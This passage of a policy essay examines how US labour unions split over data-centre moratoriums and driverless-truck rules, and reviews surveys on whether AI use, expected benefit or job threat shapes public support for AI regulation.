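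The Alliance expects its members to persuade legislators and city councils in person, which construction unions do well. Mike Monroe, chief of staff of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), the trades' federation, told Bloomberg Law that companies find it "helpful to have us in the room." The Alliance also has a budget of several million dollars and has run advertisements appealing to Abbott, but unlike the AI industry's political funds, it did not set out to spend heavily on the 2026 congressional races.

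The companies are most likely paying to spread an opinion the unions already held. Delivery platforms in Spain also supported riders' associations, but these unions are much older than the AI industry and collect their own dues. The electricians were fighting moratoriums four months before the Alliance existed. The unions also ask for things that cost developers money, such as higher wages.

The unions had ties to the companies, however. NABTU and OpenAI had announced a collaboration on labour standards and apprenticeships in March, and Microsoft expanded its own partnership with NABTU in April. A union that relies on a company for training programmes and work may hesitate to criticise that company, even if nobody asks the union to keep quiet.

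Some on the left think the building trades are wasting a strong position. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests in its subheading that they could ally with opponents of data centres, and says they could make demands of AI companies about safety, job protection and profits. Stephen Lerner goes further in Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), urging unions to oppose data centres outright.

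### The leaders who stood with Sanders

On April 16, leaders of several large unions joined Sanders at a press conference to demand protection from AI. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, called a race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous" (Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026)). The leaders of the car workers' union and the American Federation of Teachers also spoke.

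Sanders's moratorium had less union support than it appeared to have. Bloomberg Law found that only the leaders of National Nurses United and the flight attendants' union explicitly backed a slowdown, and of those two unions, only the nurses' union formally endorsed the bill. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' federation said that she had stood with Sanders but had not called for a moratorium. She said her union was "deferring to the AFL-CIO," although one of her union's affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, had endorsed the bill.

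The nurses had been protesting against AI for years. Hospitals had introduced software that calculated how many hours of care a patient needed and automated the handover between shifts. According to Hsu (2026), nurses argued that the software put patients in danger because it missed things an experienced nurse would see. If they are right, limits on the software would protect both their jobs and their patients, and they would lose nothing from a pause in building data centres.

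The AFL-CIO, with 65 unions and nearly 15 million workers, had to find a position that both nurses and electricians could accept. At its June convention in Minneapolis, it easily passed a resolution demanding that companies build data centres with union labour and pay their share of energy and water costs. The resolution also called for protection of workers' intellectual property and openness about the use of AI in hiring. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution fell short.

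Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, wanted strict rules on AI and criticised Gavin Newsom's executive order for offering more research when workers needed action. But she opposed the federal moratorium, arguing that hospitals and universities would need the data centres (Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026)).

Since then the AFL-CIO has concentrated on how employers use AI. It wants states to stop companies from using AI to monitor workers, and from using it to make healthcare decisions without human oversight (Bomey 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). These limits don't hurt the building trades, so the whole federation can support them.

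Weingarten's deference suggests that a union's position can depend on its allies' incomes as well as its own members'. The building trades are one of the AFL-CIO's biggest blocs, and a teachers' union gains little by fighting them over construction. The Steelworkers' 10,000 Canadian asbestos workers similarly influenced the much larger union they belonged to.

### Both sides in one Nevada union

The Nevada Teamsters, a union with 30,000 members in construction, transport and hospitality, represent both people who build data centres and people who may lose their jobs to AI. Data centres provide years of work in the north of the state. In Las Vegas, self-driving taxis compete with human drivers, robots mix drinks, and the casino company MGM laid off about 200 call centre workers in 2025. The consultancy RCG Economics estimates that AI and automation could put up to 92,000 hospitality jobs in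 southern Nevada at risk by 2035, about a third of the total.

Some Teamsters wanted to halt or slow the building of data centres, while others welcomed the boom. In April the union's political director, Ross Kinson, began looking for a common position. The union then interviewed more than 180 candidates before the November elections. It was unlikely to back anyone who opposed strong worker protections or wanted an outright ban on new data centres. This compromise closely resembles the AFL-CIO's.

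Larry Goldfinger, a valet for nearly three decades, knocked on doors for the union's candidates. He worried that people in their thirties would not be able to raise a family on casino work the way he had. Still, he told Reuters, "We are not against the changes," and he wanted a say in them.

Other Nevada unions also disagree about data centres, though without a serious rift so far (Reynolds 2026, *Some Nevada unions love data centers*). One teachers' union, CCEA, proposed tying data centres to school funding. Another, the Nevada State Education Association, called the proposal a "pro-data center policy with some education funding attached," according to Nevada Current. Both unions represent teachers whose schools could use the money, so income can't explain their disagreement.

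### Why the Teamsters want a driver in the driverless truck

Nationally, the Teamsters' main AI campaign is about vehicles. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wants to keep self-driving taxis and trucks off the road unless they carry a safety operator, a trained person who can take over. A Nevada bill would have required an operator in commercial vehicles over 26,000 pounds. It passed the state Senate in April 2025, according to Teamsters (2025). A Massachusetts bill would cover autonomous vehicles generally, which would effectively ban driverless rides (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

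The idea has some Republican support. In June 2026 Senator Josh Hawley told the Teamsters that Congress should bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers (Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026)).

Unlike a harness rule, this one protects the worker's income at his employer's expense, and the employer loses driving time as well as the wage. A self-driving truck doesn't need sleep, so it might drive 20 hours a day. If its operator had to obey the same limits as other truckers, it would have to stop after 11 hours and would cover little more than half the distance.

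The union presents the requirement as a way to protect both jobs and the public. In testimony for the Nevada bill, it called driverless trucks "dangerous and inferior tech" (Teamsters 2025). Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that a robotaxi's value to its maker comes from getting rid of the driver, at the expense of public safety.

Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, answers that trucking is "a very dangerous job" that damages drivers' health. He has a commercial interest, but a crash can't kill a driver who isn't in the truck. If driverless trucks are safer than human drivers, requiring a human operator would keep people in a dangerous job without making anyone else safer. If they are worse in unusual situations, an operator could save lives, but only if he is still paying attention after hours of watching the truck drive itself.

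Unlike the case for saving the job, the safety case for a human operator depends on how well the machine drives. If reliable evidence showed that driverless trucks crashed much less often, a union concerned mainly with safety would stop demanding an operator. The Teamsters probably wouldn't, because their members would still lose their jobs. This doesn't make their current warnings false, but it is a reason to get the evidence from other sources.

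Offering to compensate drivers for lost jobs would be another way to find out what they object to. The Las Vegas culinary union's 2023 contract with MGM promises workers advance notice of job losses caused by AI, along with severance pay and healthcare. If the Teamsters would accept generous terms of that kind for truckers, their objection is mainly economic.

### Bargaining and blocking

Construction unions have gained a lot by negotiating over data centres. In May, Shapiro proposed standards for Pennsylvania that he had written with union leaders. Developers would have to submit plans for training workers, pay the prevailing wage (the going local rate for each trade) and create at least 200 construction jobs. In New Jersey, after lobbying by a carpenters' union, legislators quickly advanced a bill that makes tax breaks for data centres conditional on wage or labour standards. Twelve other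 states already attach such conditions, according to Plautz.

Even Hochul's moratorium offers something to unions. Her order requires the state's development agency to draw up a framework covering prevailing wages, local hiring, apprenticeships and project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions for a whole project before it starts. The Sanders bill requires union jobs with similar terms. The electricians want those terms, but under the bill they would get better jobs only after a halt of unknown length.

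The unions have also blocked rules, including some much milder than a moratorium. Their opposition helped defeat bills to regulate data centres in Illinois and Pennsylvania. In Colorado, State Senator Cathy Kipp proposed a bill with clean energy requirements and other restrictions, then tried to win labour's support by adding tax breaks for developers. "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted," she said. A labour coalition still opposed the bill, warning that developers would build in Wyoming instead, and she withdrew it in May.

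Unlike Spain's coal miners, Colorado's unions were bargaining during a boom and could expect plenty of work even if no bill passed. The tax breaks would also have gone to developers, so construction workers would have gained only if the breaks brought more projects to the state.

Maine provides the clearest evidence of what unions would not accept. Unions there supported a bill to study possible restrictions on data centres, then withdrew their support when legislators added a temporary ban. Nothing else in the bill changed, so the ban almost certainly turned them against it. The governor vetoed the bill.

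Some unions have also threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose data centres (Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*). Hochul, Abbott and Shapiro still tightened rules in an election year, when data centres were unpopular with many voters.

The labour standards unions obtained cover wages, worker training and jobs, and would apply equally to a warehouse. A data centre could meet them and still be used to train an AI model nobody has tested. Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia University, told Plautz that a data centre can provide good union jobs and still raise questions about its effects on the community and the environment.

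### AI income or building income?

Unions whose members build data centres generally opposed a halt, while the two union leaders who most clearly wanted a slowdown represent nurses and flight attendants. This is roughly the pattern to expect if unions were protecting their members' income. The teachers' federation and the Massachusetts AFL-CIO fit that explanation less well, unless they took their position out of loyalty to other unions.

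But the electricians' income comes from construction, and they would probably have fought a halt to any other kind of large project. Marc Poulos of the operating engineers' union in Illinois told Plautz, "Like any other industry, we want to build all these things." Vachon compares the dispute to the one over climate change, in which unions also divided over jobs. The episode therefore shows that construction workers defend construction projects, but it is weaker evidence about software companies, freelancers and others whose income depends on what AI does after the data centre is finished.

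The electricians' memo, the Alliance's statements and the fights in Colorado and Maine all concerned construction, so it remains unknown whether any union has opposed testing or oversight of AI models themselves. The electricians did oppose a federal bill that would require government approval before release, but they gave the ban on construction as their reason.

Testing by itself would barely affect electricians' income. They might object if AI companies ordered fewer data centres because approvals were refused or delayed, or if OpenAI asked its new allies for help against a testing law. The MONITOR Act would be a much better test of their motives, because it would require approval before release without stopping any construction. If the electricians supported that bill or did not oppose it, their dispute with Sanders would have been about the building work.

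## What surveys show about AI dependence and support for rules

The electricians' union has stated its position on a halt to data centres, but nobody seems to have polled its members on testing AI models. Researchers have surveyed two related groups, people who use AI and people who expect to gain from it. Both tend to want somewhat weaker rules than everyone else, but the differences are mostly small. The surveys also provide little evidence about people whose income depends on AI.

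### American opinion in 2026

In February 2026, 63 percent of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In a poll by YouGov (2026) at the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said it was advancing too quickly. Among adults under 45, 28 percent thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older people.

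Someone can think AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular rule. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a survey that asked more directly about regulation, with a question on whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. Of the 1,330 US citizens surveyed between February 17 and March 20, 2026, 65 percent said too little and 8 percent said too much.

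Optimists were less eager for regulation. Among people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country over the next ten years, 83 percent said the government had done too little. Among those who expected a very positive effect, 43 percent said so and 53 percent thought the amount was about right. At most 4 percent of this group thought there was too much. Only about 90 people in the sample were this optimistic, so the true figures for them could easily be ten points higher or lower. Their satisfaction with existing rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there were few American AI rules to object to in early 2026.

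### Does using AI change people's minds?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three statements were about slowing AI down, including "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." Three others were about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. The average answer leaned slightly in favour of both, at 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for the bans.

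People with more exposure to AI were less supportive of slowing it down. The researchers measured exposure on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily). People 1.4 points higher on that scale scored about a quarter of a point lower on support for a slowdown, a small effect (0.16 standard deviations). The link between exposure and support for a ban was even weaker and could be due to chance.

This measure of exposure combines how often people encounter AI systems with how often they see news or stories about AI. A person who reads about AI every day but never uses it would get the same score as a daily user who never reads about it. The link between exposure and views on a slowdown also disappeared once the researchers accounted for trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. People who use AI may come to trust it and therefore want fewer limits, or more trusting people may use it more.

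An experiment can separate these explanations. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They gave everyone three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, and randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it. The ChatGPT group was then 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity, or to agree that "the government should limit the use of some forms of AI." People answered straight after the tasks, so the effect may not last.

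The ChatGPT group was no more worried about losing their jobs, yet they became more supportive of government help for workers, above all retraining. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that concern for society outweighed self-interest. That may be true of the group's views on welfare, but their views on AI rules shifted as we would expect from self-interest. Someone who expects to benefit from AI can oppose limits on it and still want the government to help people who lose out.

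An earlier Spanish experiment found nearly the reverse. Information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing it down, but not for compensating the people it harmed. Trying a useful tool and reading about its dangers may shift people's views in different directions.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans' views of AI had soured as their use of it increased. If using AI makes people want fewer limits, opinion should have softened instead. Other surveys also show use rising. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of people who never used AI at work fell from 58 to 45 percent between April and November 2025, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024.

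This doesn't contradict the British experiment, because AI use would have only a tiny effect on national opinion. If 13 in 100 people started using AI at work, and each became 10 percentage points less likely to want limits, national support would fall by 1.3 points. News about layoffs or electricity bills could easily outweigh that.

### People who expect to gain

The largest of these studies, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation," again on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

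Occupation made no significant difference to the answers. The researchers suggest this is because worries about jobs are widely shared. But they sorted people into only four groups, one of them for people outside the labour force. An AI engineer would probably be in the same group as a dentist, so even if AI engineers strongly opposed regulation, the comparison would hardly show it.

The researchers then showed people nine pairs of imaginary regulations and had them choose one from each pair. Each regulation aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or innovation in AI. Either governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed for safety rather than innovation.

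This preference for safety was weaker among people who expected AI to benefit them. It was also 8.5 points weaker among 1,632 people with high incomes, high education levels and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these advantages. Yet support for regulation in general rose with income and education. So the kinds of people who agree most strongly that AI needs regulation may also give safety less weight when it competes with innovation, which the general question could not have shown.

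Self-interest might explain the elite's answers, since they are more likely to own shares or to do work that AI makes more productive. But they preferred government rules to companies' own rules more strongly than other people did, which is odd if they were protecting income they get from AI companies. This comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

Income alone doesn't explain the differences between countries either. The preference for safety was weakest in China and India. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there put more weight on growth because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of development. But the preference was among the strongest in the United States, which also has a very large AI sector.

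In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults in April and May 2021 about AI in general and six uses of it, including predictive policing and medical diagnosis. People who expected AI to benefit them or society were more willing to see it used, but this expectation had little to do with their support for governing it.

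They also surveyed 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Almost all had worked in computing or another technical field, so they are the closest group in these studies to people who earn their living from AI. The students supported using AI more than the public did, but were no more supportive of regulating it. However, the survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and many of the students probably had jobs that did not depend on AI.

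### Workers who expect AI to take their jobs

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested whether a threat to people's jobs makes them want regulation. They showed people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. On average, neither kind of news changed opinions much compared with a placebo. But people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI. These people became more favourable to regulation, as the researchers had predicted, especially when the news concerned their own type of job.

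This fits the freelance designer who would support delaying the next model because it might replace her. It also suggests that people have to believe a threat before it changes their minds. Someone who knows little about AI may not see how a news story about it relates to his job.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. About 37 percent of workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and DeepMind supported the survey.

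Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them tended to have milder views of what AI would do to their country's politics. Jacobs divided workers by what they valued most about their jobs and found this pattern in all four groups. The middle column of the table shows how many standard deviations milder workers' views were for each standard deviation increase in their expectation that AI would replace them.

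| What the worker values most | How much milder the view of AI | Share of those expecting replacement who think AI will be good for the number of jobs in their industry |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 0.08 | 23% |
| The work itself | 0.19 | 44% |
| Community at work | 0.22 | 48% |
| Status | 0.30 | 54% |

The right-hand column suggests an explanation. Many workers who expect AI to replace their job also expect it to create work in their industry. They may imagine AI taking over their current tasks while they move on to something better. The pattern is strongest in the groups with the most workers who hold both expectations.

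When Jacobs looked instead at how much harm workers expected AI to do to jobs in their industry, the result reversed. The more harm they expected, the worse they thought AI would be for politics. This may be partly because the two questions are similar, and somebody who dislikes AI will probably rate it poorly on both. Still, expecting job losses across one's industry seems to be a better sign of hostility to AI than expecting to lose one's own job.

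The study shows that workers who expect AI to take their jobs aren't necessarily hostile to it. This doesn't mean that expecting replacement makes people like AI, since frequent users may both enjoy AI and see how much of their job it can do. In Denmark and especially India, people who used AI at work tended to expect more strongly that it would automate their jobs and to worry less about its effects on society. The Indian sample came from an online panel in which 77 percent had degrees, so it isn't good evidence about most Indian workers.

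Jacobs also didn't ask about AI rules. A worker may think AI will be good for politics and still want the government to test models before release. The study's results can predict who will support such tests only if people who like AI want weaker rules, and the evidence for that comes from other surveys.

### Using AI and living off it

None of these studies separated people who use AI from people who earn their living from it. The electrician in the earlier example might never open a chatbot, yet half his income comes from building data centres. A retired teacher might ask a chatbot for recipes every day and lose no income if it disappeared. A survey that compares users with non-users would count the teacher as more dependent on AI than the electrician.

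Asking about income would help, but an ordinary poll would still include too few people whose livelihood depends on AI to measure their views accurately. If they made up 3 percent of adults, a poll of 1,300 people would include about 39 of them, and its estimate of their support for a rule could be off by 16 points in either direction. Even if they were 30 points less supportive than everyone else, that would lower overall support by less than one point. A poll can therefore show strong public support for regulation even if people who depend on AI strongly oppose it.

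To study people whose income depends on AI, researchers would have to seek them out, for example through electricians' unions, AI companies and websites where freelancers find work. Researchers have surveyed coal communities about compensation for mine closures, but nobody seems to have run a similar survey of people who build data centres.

### Putting a price on the rule

People can tell a pollster that AI needs regulation without giving anything up, and "regulation" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban. In June 2023, for example, interviewers phoned 1,506 people in Germany and asked them to say yes or no to whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found that the answers depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were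 adequate. The freelance designer could answer yes because she wants models tested, which would cost her $48 a year, and still oppose a ban that would cost her $18,000.

There seems to be no published survey that names an AI safety rule and tells people what it would cost them. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* summarises the closest one, a Politico poll about the cost of building data centres. In that poll, 37 percent of respondents supported a new data centre in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

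The first $5 therefore reduced support more than the next $45 did. People may object to paying anything for a company's building, or the question may have reminded them of other complaints about data centres. Because this cost came from expanding AI rather than restricting it, the poll can't show how much support a safety rule would keep if people had to pay for it. But it does show how quickly approval can fall once people hear what they would pay.

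A better survey would compare people who get different shares of their income from AI. It would describe one rule, such as government approval before a model's release, and randomly tell each person that the rule would cost them nothing, $50 a month or $500 a month. It would also tell some people that a fund would repay them, and others that all their competitors would bear the same cost.

If promising repayment restored support, the objection would probably be economic, like that of a roofer who wears his harness once somebody pays for the lost time. If support recovered when competitors had to pay too, the respondents would resemble Bill, the trucker who would accept a limit that everyone obeyed. The survey would have to be anonymous, since staff at an AI company may not want their employer to know they favour a rule that would hurt its sales.

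Jacobs used a similar method to find out how much people valued their jobs, asking workers whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income. The offers started at 60 percent of their salary and rose in steps to 120 percent. About three-quarters said they would quit for their full salary or less, but a fifth refused even 120 percent. People may answer differently when the offer is real, but if an AI safety rule eliminated these workers' jobs, some of them would probably oppose it even on full pay.
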